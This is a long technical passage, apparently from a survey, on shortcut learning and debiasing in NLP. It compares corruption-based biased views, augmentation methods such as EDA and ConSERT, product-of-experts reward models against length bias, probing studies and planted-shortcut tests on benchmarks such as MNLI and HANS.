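Spoofing is most serious when a researcher zeroes values in a finished model and treats the drop in accuracy as lost information. As in a permutation test, some of the drop comes from the unfamiliar input. Spoofing is less of a problem for FairFlow, which trains its head on zeroed representations, so the head can adapt to them. But a representation with about 691 zeros is easy to recognise, and the head could learn to give undecided predictions whenever it receives one. Replacing the values with their averages would make the damage less obvious, but it would not make the operation selective, because the same 77 values would survive.

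### Noise in a reward model that favours long responses

Shen and colleagues disturbed a model's internal values at the start of the network, with response length in mind as the shortcut. If people often prefer the longer of two responses, a reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward length, and a chatbot trained with that reward model will write longer responses that are not necessarily more helpful.

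They combined two reward models in a product of experts. The main expert was a language model with about 7 billion parameters, and the biased expert was a weak model with 560 million parameters, trained at a higher learning rate. They added random Gaussian noise to the biased expert's token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its input words. They then used only the main expert to train the chatbot.

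Their published formula takes the logarithm of each reward, although rewards can be negative. A simpler version adds the scores. Write Δ_main and Δ_bias for how much higher each expert scores the preferred response than the rejected one. The combined probability of the preferred response is

P = σ(Δ_main + Δ_bias),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The effect on the main expert is the same as in classification. If Δ_main is 0.5, its gradient has a magnitude of 0.38 without the biased expert. The gradient shrinks to 0.08 if people preferred the longer response and the biased expert gives it a lead of 2, and grows to 0.82 if they preferred the shorter one.

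The noise is meant to hide the meaning of the words without changing their number. How well this works depends on the amount of noise, which Shen and colleagues do not include in their list of settings. If there is too little, each embedding stays closer to its own word than to any other, and the biased expert can still identify the words. Even strong noise mostly hides details. A model that averages over 100 tokens reduces independent noise to a tenth, so it could still detect the topic or tone of a response, much as a model could still recognise the background in the noisy Waterbirds pictures.

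Shen and colleagues used about 4,600 prompts from Anthropic's dataset of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants. The table shows the average response length, probably in characters, since responses were limited to 512 tokens.

| Chatbot | Before reward training | Ordinary reward model | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 502 | 513 | 507 |
| LLaMA | 468 | 503 | 485 |
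| Alpaca | 513 | 689 | 586 |

The product of experts prevented at least half of the increase in length for each chatbot. The shorter responses were also slightly better. Against the ordinarily trained Alpaca, human judges gave the new version a win rate of 57.5% and GPT-4 gave it 59.6%, counting ties as half a win. The human comparison used only a limited number of responses.

The correlation between reward and length fell too, from 0.39 to 0.24 for the BLOOMZ reward model, from 0.26 to 0.24 for LLaMA and from 0.18 to 0.14 for Alpaca. Alpaca started with the weakest correlation but had the largest increase in length, so the correlation on existing responses poorly predicts how much longer a chatbot's responses will become in training.

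It is doubtful that the biased expert learned only length. When Shen and colleagues varied the size of both experts, the biased expert's accuracy at predicting people's preferences rose steadily:

| Size of both experts | Biased expert | Main expert |
|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 56.4% | 57.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| 3 billion | 62.3% | 63.2% |
| 7.1 billion | 66.7% | 67.5% |

A rule that always prefers the longer response is equally accurate at every network size, so the larger biased experts must have learned something else. They did almost as well as the main experts. The 560-million-parameter expert in the main experiments probably learned less about content, but Shen and colleagues don't compare it with a simple length rule.

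The noise seems to have made little difference. It changed the biased expert's accuracy by 0.15 points and the main expert's by 0.42, however the ablation table is read. The table labels one row as lacking the product of experts and another as lacking noise, but the row labelled as lacking noise has the best main expert, so the labels probably mean the opposite of what is written. Most of the benefit could have come from using a small second model, as in the experiments with TinyBERT.

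Noise is also an indirect way to isolate length, which anyone can measure by counting words. Later work used such counts more directly. In *A Long Way to Go*, Prasann Singhal and colleagues found that a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement chatbots gained from ordinary reward training. In 2024, Lichang Chen and colleagues introduced ODIN, a reward model with two heads. They trained one head to follow response length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, then discarded the first. This almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length without corrupting any text or internal values.

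## The same operations as meaning-preserving augmentation

FairFlow trains a model to be undecided on a shuffled sentence, assuming that shuffling destroys the evidence for the label. Some data augmentation methods shuffle and delete words on the opposite assumption, that the altered sentence keeps its meaning. These methods train on the altered copies as well as the original examples.

Papers on both approaches report gains. One reason is that augmentation often changes only a few words, but ConSERT, a method for representing sentences, shuffles them as thoroughly as FairFlow does. The task probably matters more, because you can usually tell what a sentence is about from its words in any order. That is often enough to judge its topic or tone, but not always enough for inference.

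### EDA keeps the label

*EDA* (easy data augmentation; Wei and Zou, 2019) alters sentences in four ways: replacing words with synonyms, inserting synonyms at random positions, swapping pairs of words, or deleting words. It picks one of these at random for each copy and keeps the original label. In one example, a film comment with swapped words ends "played out on roads back the of life".

The parameter α controls the amount of damage. A sentence of l words gets α·l swaps, and deletion removes each word with probability α. At α = 0.1, the 13-word bamboo premise gets one swap, which leaves at least eight of its twelve pairs of adjacent words intact.

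The table shows average accuracy for a recurrent and a convolutional network on five tasks, such as judging the sentiment of reviews and sorting questions by type. None of the tasks involves comparing two sentences.

| Training examples | Without EDA | With EDA | Recommended α | Copies per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 76.9 | 79.9 | 0.05 | 16 |
| 2,000 | 84.6 | 85.4 | 0.05 | 8 |
| 5,000 | 86.9 | 87.8 | 0.1 | 4 |
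| All | 87.8 | 88.6 | 0.1 | 4 |

To check whether altered sentences kept their original labels, Wei and Zou trained a network on unaltered product comments labelled as pros or cons. They then gave it test sentences with nine altered copies of each and plotted the network's internal representations. The copies lay close to their originals, so Wei and Zou concluded that most had kept their labels.

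This check can't distinguish edits that preserve meaning from edits that change it without affecting the network's output. A network that only counts words would map a swapped copy to the same point as its original, even if the swap had reversed the meaning. Gupta and colleagues observed similar insensitivity in RoBERTa and treated it as a fault.

Gains from augmentation also don't prove that an operation preserves the label. According to the survey *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* (2023), swapping and deletion improve models more than synonym replacement and insertion do, although they are less likely to preserve the label. Wei and Zou accept that some augmented copies may have the wrong label, and suggest that a little noise helps prevent overfitting.

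EDA helps pretrained models much less. In *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020) tested EDA and back-translation (translating a sentence into German and back) on six datasets. With the full training sets of up to about 9,000 examples, the better of the two techniques raised average accuracy by 0.61 points for BERT and 0.03 for RoBERTa, and lowered it by 0.01 for XLNet. They suspect that pretraining already provides the variety that augmentation adds. If so, current models, which are trained on far more text, should gain even less.

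The exception was BERT on MNLI, which improved by more than 2% in relative terms. Longpre and colleagues suggest that augmentation may have spread artefacts such as "not" more evenly across the labels. Swapping and random deletion can't do this, so any such effect would have to come from rewording. For example, if 80 of 100 hypotheses with "not" are contradictions, and deletion removes the word from a tenth of the contradictions and a tenth of the rest, then 72 of the 90 that keep it are contradictions, which is still 80%.

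### ConSERT treats damaged copies as the same sentence

In *ConSERT*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2021) wanted the similarity between sentence representations to match the sentences' similarity in meaning. BERT's own representations do this badly. On a standard test, they gave almost all sentence pairs a cosine similarity between 0.6 and 1.0, including pairs that people considered unrelated.

ConSERT needs no labels. It makes two altered views of each sentence in a batch and trains BERT to match each view with its partner. For views i and j of the same sentence, with representations rᵢ and rⱼ, the loss is

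L = −log [ exp(sim(rᵢ, rⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(rᵢ, rₖ)/τ) ],

where sim is the cosine similarity, τ is 0.1 and the sum covers every view in the batch except i. In most experiments a batch had 96 sentences, so each view had one partner and 190 views of other sentences to be distinguished from. The similarities below are invented.

| Similarity to partner | Similarity to every other view | Loss |
|---|---|---|
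| 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.16 |

The first row resembles untrained BERT, where all sentences are similar to each other. High similarity between a sentence and its partner lowers the loss only if the other sentences are less similar to it.

Yan and colleagues altered the token embeddings that enter BERT in four ways:

- **Token shuffling** gives all the tokens random positions.
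- **Token cutoff** erases 15% of the tokens.
- **Feature cutoff** erases 20% of the embedding's dimensions, the same ones for every token.
- **Dropout** sets 20% of the individual values to zero.

The last two resemble FairFlow's zeroing, but they remove far fewer values and do so before BERT processes the text, so the later layers can compensate.

ConSERT tested its representations on seven datasets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The score is the rank correlation between the model's similarities and the human ratings, multiplied by 100. ConSERT raised BERT-base's average from 53.9 to 72.7. Token shuffling was the most effective operator, slightly ahead of token cutoff. Feature cutoff and dropout each added roughly 4 points over training with the same loss and no corruption. The best combination used shuffling for one view and feature cutoff for the other.

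The score still rose to 63.8 without any corruption. The two views were identical in that case, so the whole gain came from pushing different sentences apart. That gain is more than half of ConSERT's improvement. Some of FairFlow's gain could come from a similar effect, since its loss also pushes intact examples apart.

### Opposite targets for one shuffled sentence

The methods want different things from a model that receives the shuffled bamboo hypothesis, "sticks for not her a taking any is money woman of":

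| Method | Target for the shuffled copy |
|---|---|
| Augmentation with the original label | "Contradiction", given the premise |
| ConSERT | A representation close to that of the original sentence |
| FairFlow | A probability of one third for each label, given the premise |

Augmentation that keeps the original label trains the model to use whatever evidence remains after the shuffle. That evidence includes the comparison between selling sticks and taking money, but also the word "not", so the augmentation could strengthen the shortcut that FairFlow tries to remove.

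If ConSERT's training succeeded completely, the original and the shuffled copy would have the same representation, and no classifier that uses it could be 95% confident on one and uncertain on the other. But the loss only requires the copy to be much closer to its original than to unrelated sentences. A cosine similarity of 0.9 leaves an angle of about 26 degrees, which may be enough for a classifier to distinguish the shuffled text and treat it differently. The two targets conflict in principle, but one network could come close to meeting both.

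ConSERT's target also doesn't involve inference. To match the shuffled copy with its original, a model only has to find the sentence about a woman, money and sticks among 95 others on different subjects, which it can do without encoding who is taking money from whom.

### The amount of corruption

Gupta and colleagues reconcile the assumptions simply by proposing that models should be robust to small changes and reject large ones that destroy the useful information. EDA's results fit this. When Wei and Zou varied α from 0.05 to 0.5, swapping worked well up to 0.2 and less well from 0.3, where they compare it to shuffling the whole sentence. Deletion gave the largest gains at low rates but did serious harm at high ones. They explain that a sentence is probably unintelligible without half its words, which is the share FairFlow deletes.

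The boundary is hard to place, however. *NL-Augmenter* (2021), a collection of text transformations, includes random deletion at a default rate of 25% and warns that it is likely to change the meaning. For sentence representations, even less may be too much. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, used a loss like ConSERT's but passed the same intact sentence through BERT twice, so that the views differed only through BERT's usual 10% dropout. This scored 82.5 on a similarity test. They then deleted words as well:

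| Words deleted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5 |
| One word | 75.9 |
| 10% | 75.9 |
| 20% | 72.2 |
| 30% | 68.2 |

This seems to contradict ConSERT, where deleting 15% of the tokens helped. The baseline probably explains the difference, because Yan and colleagues had switched off BERT's usual dropout. When Gao and colleagues also switched it off, intact sentences scored 71.1 and deleting one word raised this to 74.2. Deletion therefore works better than two identical views but worse than light dropout throughout the network. *Debiased Contrastive Learning of Unsupervised Sentence Representations* (2022) also found that dropout worked better than shuffling or cutoff.

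Too much dropout also removes the benefit. Gao and colleagues' score fell from 82.5 at a dropout rate of 10% to 71.0 at 50%, about the same as with no dropout.

*CLEAR* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest evidence that an operation's strength alone doesn't determine whether it is treated as meaning-preserving. It trained the model to treat two copies of a text as the same after deleting 70% of the tokens from each. That rate worked best in small-scale trials of rates from 30% to 90%. The deletion is more destructive than FairFlow's token drop, which uses the opposite training target.

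This can work partly because the text is long. Wu and colleagues used the method during pretraining, on passages of up to 512 tokens. If two copies of a full passage each keep a random 30% of its tokens, they have about 9% of the original in common, or 46 tokens, which is plenty to recognise the subject. Two copies of the bamboo premise would have about one word in common.

After ordinary fine-tuning on intact examples, the model averaged 85.7 on the GLUE tasks, compared with 83.5 for RoBERTa-base. On the inference tasks, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 79.4% on RTE but fell from 87.2% to 86.8% on MNLI. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't strict, because their model also had an additional training loss. The deleted copies never had an inference label, so the gain on RTE doesn't show that such a label would still be correct after deletion.

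### The information a task needs

A small change can reverse an inference label. If "The doctor paid the actor" is both premise and hypothesis, the label is entailment. Swapping two random words of the hypothesis has a one in ten chance of producing "The actor paid the doctor", which the premise doesn't entail. EDA would still label the pair "entailment", which would train the model to follow the word-overlap rule that HANS tests. The swap hardly affects the topic, though, and a similarity model could reasonably give the two sentences a high score.

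Gao and colleagues trained one model only on contradictory NLI pairs, teaching it to represent the two sentences in each pair similarly. It scored 77.6 on a similarity test, slightly above the 75.9 they got by pairing each sentence with a copy that lacked one word. The comparison is rough because the training texts differed. But a model can evidently do fairly well on the test after learning to treat contradictory sentences as equivalent, because they usually describe the same scene. Training on entailment pairs instead raised the score to 84.9, and also training the model to separate contradictory pairs raised it to 86.2.

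This fits the formal account by Puli and colleagues, in which shuffling removes a task signal that depends on how the parts are arranged. Shuffling is therefore most likely to preserve the label in sentiment and topic tasks, where single words often reveal the answer, and most likely to destroy it in examples like those in HANS. Most ordinary NLI pairs fall in between.

### Targets between the two

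A model doesn't have to be either fully confident or fully undecided on a corrupted copy. Choi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *SoftEDA*, kept EDA's operations but softened the labels of the copies. With K labels, the target is

(1 − s) · y + s/K,

where y is 1 for the original label and 0 for the others. At s = 0 this is ordinary EDA, and at s = 1 it is FairFlow's equal probabilities. Choi and colleagues tried five values between 0.1 and 0.3. In NLI, which they did not test, s = 0.3 would give the original label 80% and the other two 10% each.

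Their results with BERT suggest that the best target depends on the task:

| Task | No augmentation | EDA | Softened labels, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (grammar) | 75.4 | 74.9 | 75.4 to 76.9 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 89.7 | 90.5 | 89.5 to 90.6 |

All five softened versions beat ordinary EDA on CoLA, but only one did on SST-2. This fits the idea that swapping words usually preserves sentiment but not grammar, though the differences are small. The largest gain over no augmentation on CoLA amounts to eight of the 527 test sentences.

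In grammaticality judgment, a shuffled sentence usually has a definite correct label, "unacceptable", so it is wrong to assume either that a model should be undecided or that it should keep the original answer. *ShufText* (2021) similarly gives shuffled sentences their own class. In NLI, giving altered inputs the fixed label "not entailment" helped BERT little on HANS. When Cheng and Amiri also tried this with five existing debiasing methods, accuracy changed by between −0.1 and +1.4 points.

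No published study appears to have compared the opposite targets directly. Yan and colleagues combined ConSERT's loss with training on NLI labels, but tested the result only on sentence similarity. To compare the targets, one could train the same model on MNLI with the same shuffled pairs, once with their original labels and once with equal probabilities, and test both versions on HANS. Repeating this at several corruption rates would show whether the better target depends on the rate.

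## Testing whether debiased models have lost the shortcut

A higher score on HANS shows that a model makes fewer mistakes when word overlap points to the wrong label, but not that the model has lost the overlap shortcut or that a corruption isolated it. Researchers who probed debiased models usually found that information about overlap was easier to extract from them than from ordinary BERT. When others planted two shortcuts in a dataset and corrected for one, the models often relied more on the other.

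A more direct way to test a corruption would be to plant a known shortcut in the text and measure how well a classifier can recover the shortcut and, separately, the true label from the corrupted view. No published study appears to have done this for shuffling, dropping, early layers and zeroing together.

### What a gain on HANS can mean

If a biased view captures word overlap, using it to correct the main model should raise accuracy on HANS, but HANS scores also rise for other reasons.

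One of them is general regularisation, meaning any change to training that stops a model from fitting its data too closely. Mixup, for example, trains a model on blends of randomly chosen examples and uses no information about shortcuts. Korakakis and colleagues found that it raised BERT-base from 62.4% to 69.3% on HANS. That 6.9-point gain is nearly as large as FairFlow's 7.7, so gains of this size don't require a biased view.

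Gains on HANS don't necessarily carry over to other data either. On GLUE-X, which tests models on text from new sources, mixup raised average accuracy only from 69.3% to 69.4%. Three debiasing methods that gained 7.5 to 10 points on HANS gained 0.1 to 0.6 points on GLUE-X.

Chance is another explanation for the apparent gain. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained ordinary BERT on MNLI five times. Across the runs, accuracy on the non-entailment pairs that target plain word overlap averaged 38.9%, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points. If the scores are normally distributed, two such runs differ by about 21 points on average. Puli and colleagues also chose their chunk size by tuning on HANS, which can add to the apparent gain.

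As a control to help separate these explanations, researchers could randomly shuffle the biased model's predictions among training examples with the same label. The main model would then receive the same mix of large and small corrections, but they would no longer be matched to the examples with the shortcut. If accuracy on HANS still rose as much as before, the content of the biased view could not be the reason.

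### Whether the main model uses the same words

Reweighting and the product of experts reduce the influence of examples that the biased model finds easy. This makes most sense if the main model would otherwise use the same shortcut on those examples. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021) tested this assumption on MNLI and the fact-checking dataset FEVER in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*.

Their main model was BERT-base with ordinary training. They compared it with two biased models: a BERT that saw only the hypothesis (or only the claim, in FEVER) and a TinyBERT that saw everything. They took the examples that both the main and the biased model labelled correctly, deleted one token at a time and recorded how much the correct label's score fell:

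effect of token j = score(x) − score(x without token j).

Each model has a list of effects for each example, and the cosine similarity between the two lists shows whether the models depended on the same tokens. Suppose deleting "never" lowers the biased model's score by 3.0 and deleting "worked" lowers it by 0.3. If the same deletions lower the main model's score by 0.3 and 3.0, respectively, the similarity is only 0.20.

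Two annotators used the lists for 1,000 examples to judge whether the models had relied on similar evidence. Cosine similarity agreed well with their judgments, so Amirkhani and Pilehvar used the judgments to set a similarity cut-off. On MNLI, BERT and the hypothesis-only model were both right on 54.8% of the pairs, and they used different evidence for 32.0% of those. With TinyBERT in place of the hypothesis-only model, the figures were 62.0% and 32.4%. On FEVER, BERT used different evidence from the claim-only model for about a third of the examples both got right, and different evidence from TinyBERT for about half.

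In one MNLI pair, the biased model predicted "contradiction" mostly from the word "never" in the hypothesis. The main model also used "worked" in the premise and "never worked" in the hypothesis, as the task requires. A product of experts would still reduce this pair's influence. Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that such down-weighting wastes training data.

They also point out that a main model that uses different words may be using a different shortcut. The result therefore doesn't mean that BERT handled a third of the easy examples properly. The annotators also didn't check the models' reasoning independently, since they based their judgments on the same lists of effects.

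However, the hypothesis-only comparison may miss some differences because it left out the effects of the premise's words. In the bamboo example, deleting "not" changes the correct label, so any good model should depend on that word. A model that compares "not taking money" with "selling" could therefore look the same in this test as one that responds only to "not".

The main model and the biased models agreed more often on contradictions than on entailments in most experiments. Amirkhani and Pilehvar suggest reducing the weights of supported claims less than those of refuted ones. They did not test shuffled text, but their method would work for a biased model trained on it if the comparison matched words rather than positions.

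### Whether the shortcut is still in the representation

Debiasing could change how a model uses a shortcut without removing the shortcut from its internal representation. To check for this, Mendelson and Belinkov trained BERT with several debiasing methods. They then trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to predict properties of each sentence pair from BERT's final representation. One probe predicted whether the hypothesis contained any of 27 negation words, another whether the premise contained every word of the hypothesis, and a third whether the hypothesis was a subsequence of the premise.

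Their main measure was compression, the number of bits needed to transmit the answers by guessing, divided by the number needed with the probe's help. They trained the probe on a growing share of the examples and counted the bits it needed for each new portion, so a property scores higher if the probe can learn it from few examples. A compression of 1 means the representation is useless for detecting the property, and 4 means the probe needs a quarter of the bits that guessing does.

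The table shows the results for MNLI. Each HANS column gives accuracy on the non-entailment pairs for one shortcut. For each debiased model here, the biased and main models trained together.

| Model | Overlap: compression | Overlap: HANS | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before fine-tuning | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary training | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
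| Product of experts, overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3 | 4.2 | 17.4 |
| Product of experts, TinyBERT | 4.2 | 73.1 | 4.3 | 27.2 |
| Debiased focal loss, overlap features | 4.0 | 67.4 | 4.4 | 28.4 |
| Debiased focal loss, TinyBERT | 4.9 | 74.0 | 4.7 | 57.6 |

Every debiased model did better on HANS than ordinary BERT, and overlap was easier to extract from each of them, as measured by compression. Strengthening debiased focal loss raised compression further. On SNLI, however, two methods improved HANS accuracy without raising compression.

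Mendelson and Belinkov also report that shortcuts tended to be easiest to extract from the most robust models. The correlation between robustness and compression was positive in six of seven comparisons, but each comparison included only six to eight models, and none of the correlations is statistically significant on its own at the 5% level. The evidence for this relationship is weaker than the evidence that debiasing raises compression.

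A probe shows what information is available to a model but not how the model uses it. Representing overlap clearly could help a model handle pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, since it could learn to detect high overlap and then rely more on word order. Mendelson and Belinkov accept that higher extractability isn't necessarily bad.

Korakakis and colleagues ran similar probes on BERT models trained with other methods. The compression for overlap was 2.9 with ordinary training and rose with eight of the nine earlier methods they tried, reaching 4.5 with one. With their own method, InterpoLL, it was 2.7. The reduction of 0.2 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.3, so overlap remained about as easy to extract as before, even though InterpoLL greatly improved HANS accuracy. The product of experts and *Just Train Twice* have identical scores and standard deviations for all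 three shortcuts, which suggests a copying error, so the details of the table need some caution.

Neither study probed FairFlow. If training the model to be undecided removes a shortcut from the encoder, the shortcut should be harder to extract with a probe. If only FairFlow's separate heads learn to be undecided, it should be about as easy to extract as before.

### Whether another shortcut takes over

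In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) studied predictions instead of representations. They built six two-label tasks and planted two shortcuts in the training data. One was a token correlated with a label, and the other depended on a match between the two inputs. They trained BERT with a biased model that relied only on the token.

Three tasks used pairs of number sequences. The model had to compare the first numbers, compare the sums of the first five numbers, or decide whether one of those sums was divisible by 7, 11 or 13. The other tasks used sentences, and the model had to recognise synonyms, apply "and" and "or", or work out who a pronoun referred to.

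The table shows the results for the product of experts. Reliance is the share of predictions that agree with the label a shortcut indicates, so 50% means the shortcut has no influence. Accuracy is measured on a test set without either shortcut.

| Task | Reliance on the token | Reliance on the match | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First numbers | 99 → 50 | 53 → 60 | 94.5 → 94.0 |
| Sums | 98 → 50 | 61 → 63 | 83.0 → 80.8 |
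| Divisibility | 98 → 50 | 69 → 99 | 49.9 → 50.0 |
| Synonyms | 90 → 50 | 75 → 100 | 67.6 → 70.1 |
| Logic | 85 → 50 | 64 → 75 | 100.0 → 93.8 |
| Pronouns | 92 → 48 | 73 → 100 | 50.2 → 50.6 |

The correction removed the token's influence in every task but increased reliance on the match, especially in tasks the model had not learned well. Reweighting produced the same pattern in all six tasks. Confidence regularisation, which makes the model less certain about biased examples, increased reliance on the match in only three of them. Ravichander and colleagues reached the same conclusions with DeBERTa-large, a stronger model.

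They also repeated the experiment with only the token shortcut in the data. The product of experts raised accuracy from 86.7% to 95.2% when the task was to compare the first numbers. But it didn't help with tasks that were too hard for the model. Accuracy stayed near 50% for divisibility and pronouns, and fell from 85.3% to 69.8% for sums.

These datasets are artificial, and real ones contain many shortcuts of varying strength. Still, the experiment shows a risk of training the biased model on corrupted text: it can correct for the shortcuts that survive, while the main model can still use those that the corruption destroyed. Dropping the premise preserves negation words but removes overlap, so it may encourage a model to rely on overlap. In experiments by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, a hypothesis-only biased model did slightly lower BERT's HANS score. Shuffling could similarly encourage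 a model to rely on shortcuts that depend on word order.

### A direct test of a corruption

Such problems would be easier to find before training a main model. Researchers could plant a shortcut S that is independent of the true label Y, apply the corruption T to every text, and then train one classifier to recover S from the corrupted text and another to recover Y. If S and Y were related, a classifier could use either one to guess the other.

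Usable information gives a natural score:

shortcut kept = I_V(T(X) → S) / I_V(X → S),

task signal kept = I_V(T(X) → Y) / I_V(X → Y).

For an ideal biased view, the first ratio is 1 and the second is 0. The classifiers should come from the same family as the biased model, because a stronger family may recover more.

The shortcut could be built from two made-up code words. For a single-word cue, the hypothesis contains one of them, and S indicates which one. For an overlap cue, each sentence contains one of the two at random, and S indicates whether they match. For an order cue, the hypothesis contains both, and S indicates which comes first. The table shows how often an ideal classifier would recover S. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Random dropping removes each token independently with probability 0.5.

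| Corruption | Single word | Overlap | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the words within each sentence | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Dropping half the tokens at random | 75% | 62.5% | About 62.5% |
| Dropping the premise | 100% | 50% | 100% |

None of these operators fully preserves all three cues. Random dropping preserves some of each, but less of the two cues that require both code words than of the third.

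Results are harder to predict for operators inside the model. BERT's first layers should preserve the single word and probably the match, but recovering order may take more layers. The effect of zeroing depends on how redundantly the network stores each cue, so it has to be determined by experiment.

The test also needs to measure how well a classifier can recover the true label, Y, from the altered text. Real MNLI pairs are a poor choice for this because their existing artefacts also help a classifier to recover Y. The number tasks avoid this problem. Suppose the label depends on which of two random ten-number sequences has the larger first number. After shuffling, the best strategy is to pick the sequence with generally larger numbers, which is right about 61% of the time. If the second sequence is missing, a classifier can guess that the first sequence has the larger first number whenever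 that number is large, which is right 75% of the time. Dropping one sequence would therefore leave more information about the label than shuffling both.

Whether shuffling destroys a planted cue also depends on the cue's design. In the number tasks, Ravichander and colleagues made the last numbers of the two sequences match for one label and the second-to-last numbers match for the other. Shuffling would destroy this cue because it would preserve the match but hide its position. In their synonym task, the two sentences open the same way for one label and differently for the other, and this cue would survive shuffling.

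The planted cues closest to the three above come from *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), who added artificial tokens to two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments. In one version a single token determined the label, in another a token mattered only if a second token was also present, and in a third the order of two tokens mattered. In the two-token versions, they also inserted one of the two into ordinary examples, so that a model could not succeed by relying on either token alone.

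Bastings and colleagues then confirmed that the models had learned the shortcuts. BERT scored at least 99.7% on test examples where only the planted cue determined the label, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. Accuracy on ordinary text hardly changed. This setup is a good basis for testing corruptions, but they used it to test methods that identify important words. It also has no overlap cue, since each example is a single text.

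*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) plants subtler shortcuts, including differences in style, and tests BERT, Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and several robustness methods. It too studies models trained on intact text. Earlier experiments with planted numbers and code words tested weak models or partial inputs, but none compared shuffling, dropping, truncating and zeroing.

### Finding artefacts without corrupted views

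The simplest alternative to a corruption is to count how often each word occurs with each label. Pointwise mutual information, a common measure, compares a label's frequency among examples with the word to its overall frequency:

PMI(w, y) = log₂ [ P(y | w) / P(y) ].

If 80% of hypotheses containing "never" are contradictions, compared with a third of all hypotheses, the pointwise mutual information between the word and the label is 1.26 bits. Rare words can reach high values by chance, and a high value doesn't make a word a shortcut. "Excellent", for example, is associated with positive film reviews because it expresses a positive opinion. *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (2024) tries to filter out such genuine evidence by penalising frequent words, which favours cues such as the name of a famous director. But some rare words are also genuine evidence, and counts of single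 words cannot reveal a shortcut based on word overlap between premise and hypothesis.

*UNMASK* avoids the last problem because its candidate shortcuts are short programs, which can also compare two sentences. In MNLI, the odds of "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present, but a model trained on this data may not use that pattern. To test whether it does, *UNMASK* has a language model rewrite examples to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label, and measures how the classifier's prediction changes.

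BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns that *UNMASK* tested in this way, and RoBERTa on six. Both models were trained on the same dataset, but RoBERTa did not use the patterns associated with contradiction that BERT used. For film reviews, the method found patterns in the data but none that the model used, and correcting for them didn't help. A corruption test that measures only the dataset would miss these differences. When an example contains several verified patterns, the language model's rewriting removes them together, so some of the effect attributed to one pattern may come from another.

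Attribution methods instead estimate how much each word contributes to a model's prediction. These methods can disagree completely. In a film review that Bastings and colleagues show, one method gives "eastwood" the highest importance and two others give it the lowest. Some popular methods also did poorly at finding even the simple shortcuts that the researchers had planted.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, use attribution to choose which words to mask. Their method has four steps:

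1. Integrated gradients, an attribution method, selects the most important words in each training example.
2. A biased model learns to predict the label from those words alone.
3. The more confident the biased model is, the more likely the method is to mask the words.
4. The main model learns to predict the label and to give similar predictions for the intact and masked texts.

The last step is the opposite of undecided training. It is also risky, because the most important words may be the real evidence. Li and colleagues give the example of masking "excellent" in a film review. Masking words only some of the time reduces this problem, and it scored 68.6% on HANS, compared with 67.4% for always masking them.

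*MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) works without identifying shortcut words. It trains one model with an extra penalty for confident mistakes, then trains another to imitate the first model's predictions and attention. During this second stage, it hides a random share of the attention positions (20% in the best setting for text) to make the model consider more of the input. Hiding positions is still a corruption, but it happens inside the network, and the target is the correct label.

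InterpoLL doesn't corrupt text either, since it only mixes the representations of easy and hard examples. The table shows the change from ordinary training that each paper reports for BERT-base.

| Method | MNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBR | 84.5 → 84.5 | 62.4 → 68.6 | 33.5 → 41.8 |
| MiMu | 83.4 → 83.8 | 61.5 → 70.7 | See below |
| InterpoLL | 84.9 → 84.6 | 62.4 → 75.6 | 33.8 → 56.9 |

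InterpoLL has the largest gains, but none of the three papers compares its method with either of the others. Korakakis and colleagues ran InterpoLL and nine earlier methods in one setup, five times each, which makes theirs the strongest comparison. Li and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues took several competing scores from earlier papers. DBR's scores for ordinary BERT also match those that Ghaddar and colleagues published in 2021 on six datasets, so DBR's gains may partly reflect differences between setups.

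InterpoLL's success doesn't depend much on which biased model finds the hard examples. HANS accuracy stayed between 74.8% and 75.6% when Korakakis and colleagues changed that model's size or training, or used the main model instead. They also report that giving 5% of training examples the wrong label lowered ordinary BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 84.9% to 41.8%, which is hard to believe because so little noise would normally cause a far smaller drop.

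*MiMu* shows why a single score can mislead. On PAWS, accuracy on question pairs with different meanings rose from 23.2% to 54.6%, but accuracy on pairs with the same meaning fell from 85.2% to 69.8%. Much of the change came from answering "same meaning" less often. The unweighted average of the two accuracies rose by 8 points. On HANS, the penalty for confident mistakes, used without the second stage, raised accuracy from 61.5% to 65.5%. That penalty doesn't specifically target overlap, so part of *MiMu*'s gain on HANS probably comes from general regularisation.

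### Shortcuts in large language models

Large language models still make mistakes that resemble shortcut use, but recent experiments mostly test shortcuts other than those in MNLI. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that recent open and closed models repeated their answer in 37 to 71% of cases after the question was negated. For example, a model might answer "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain.

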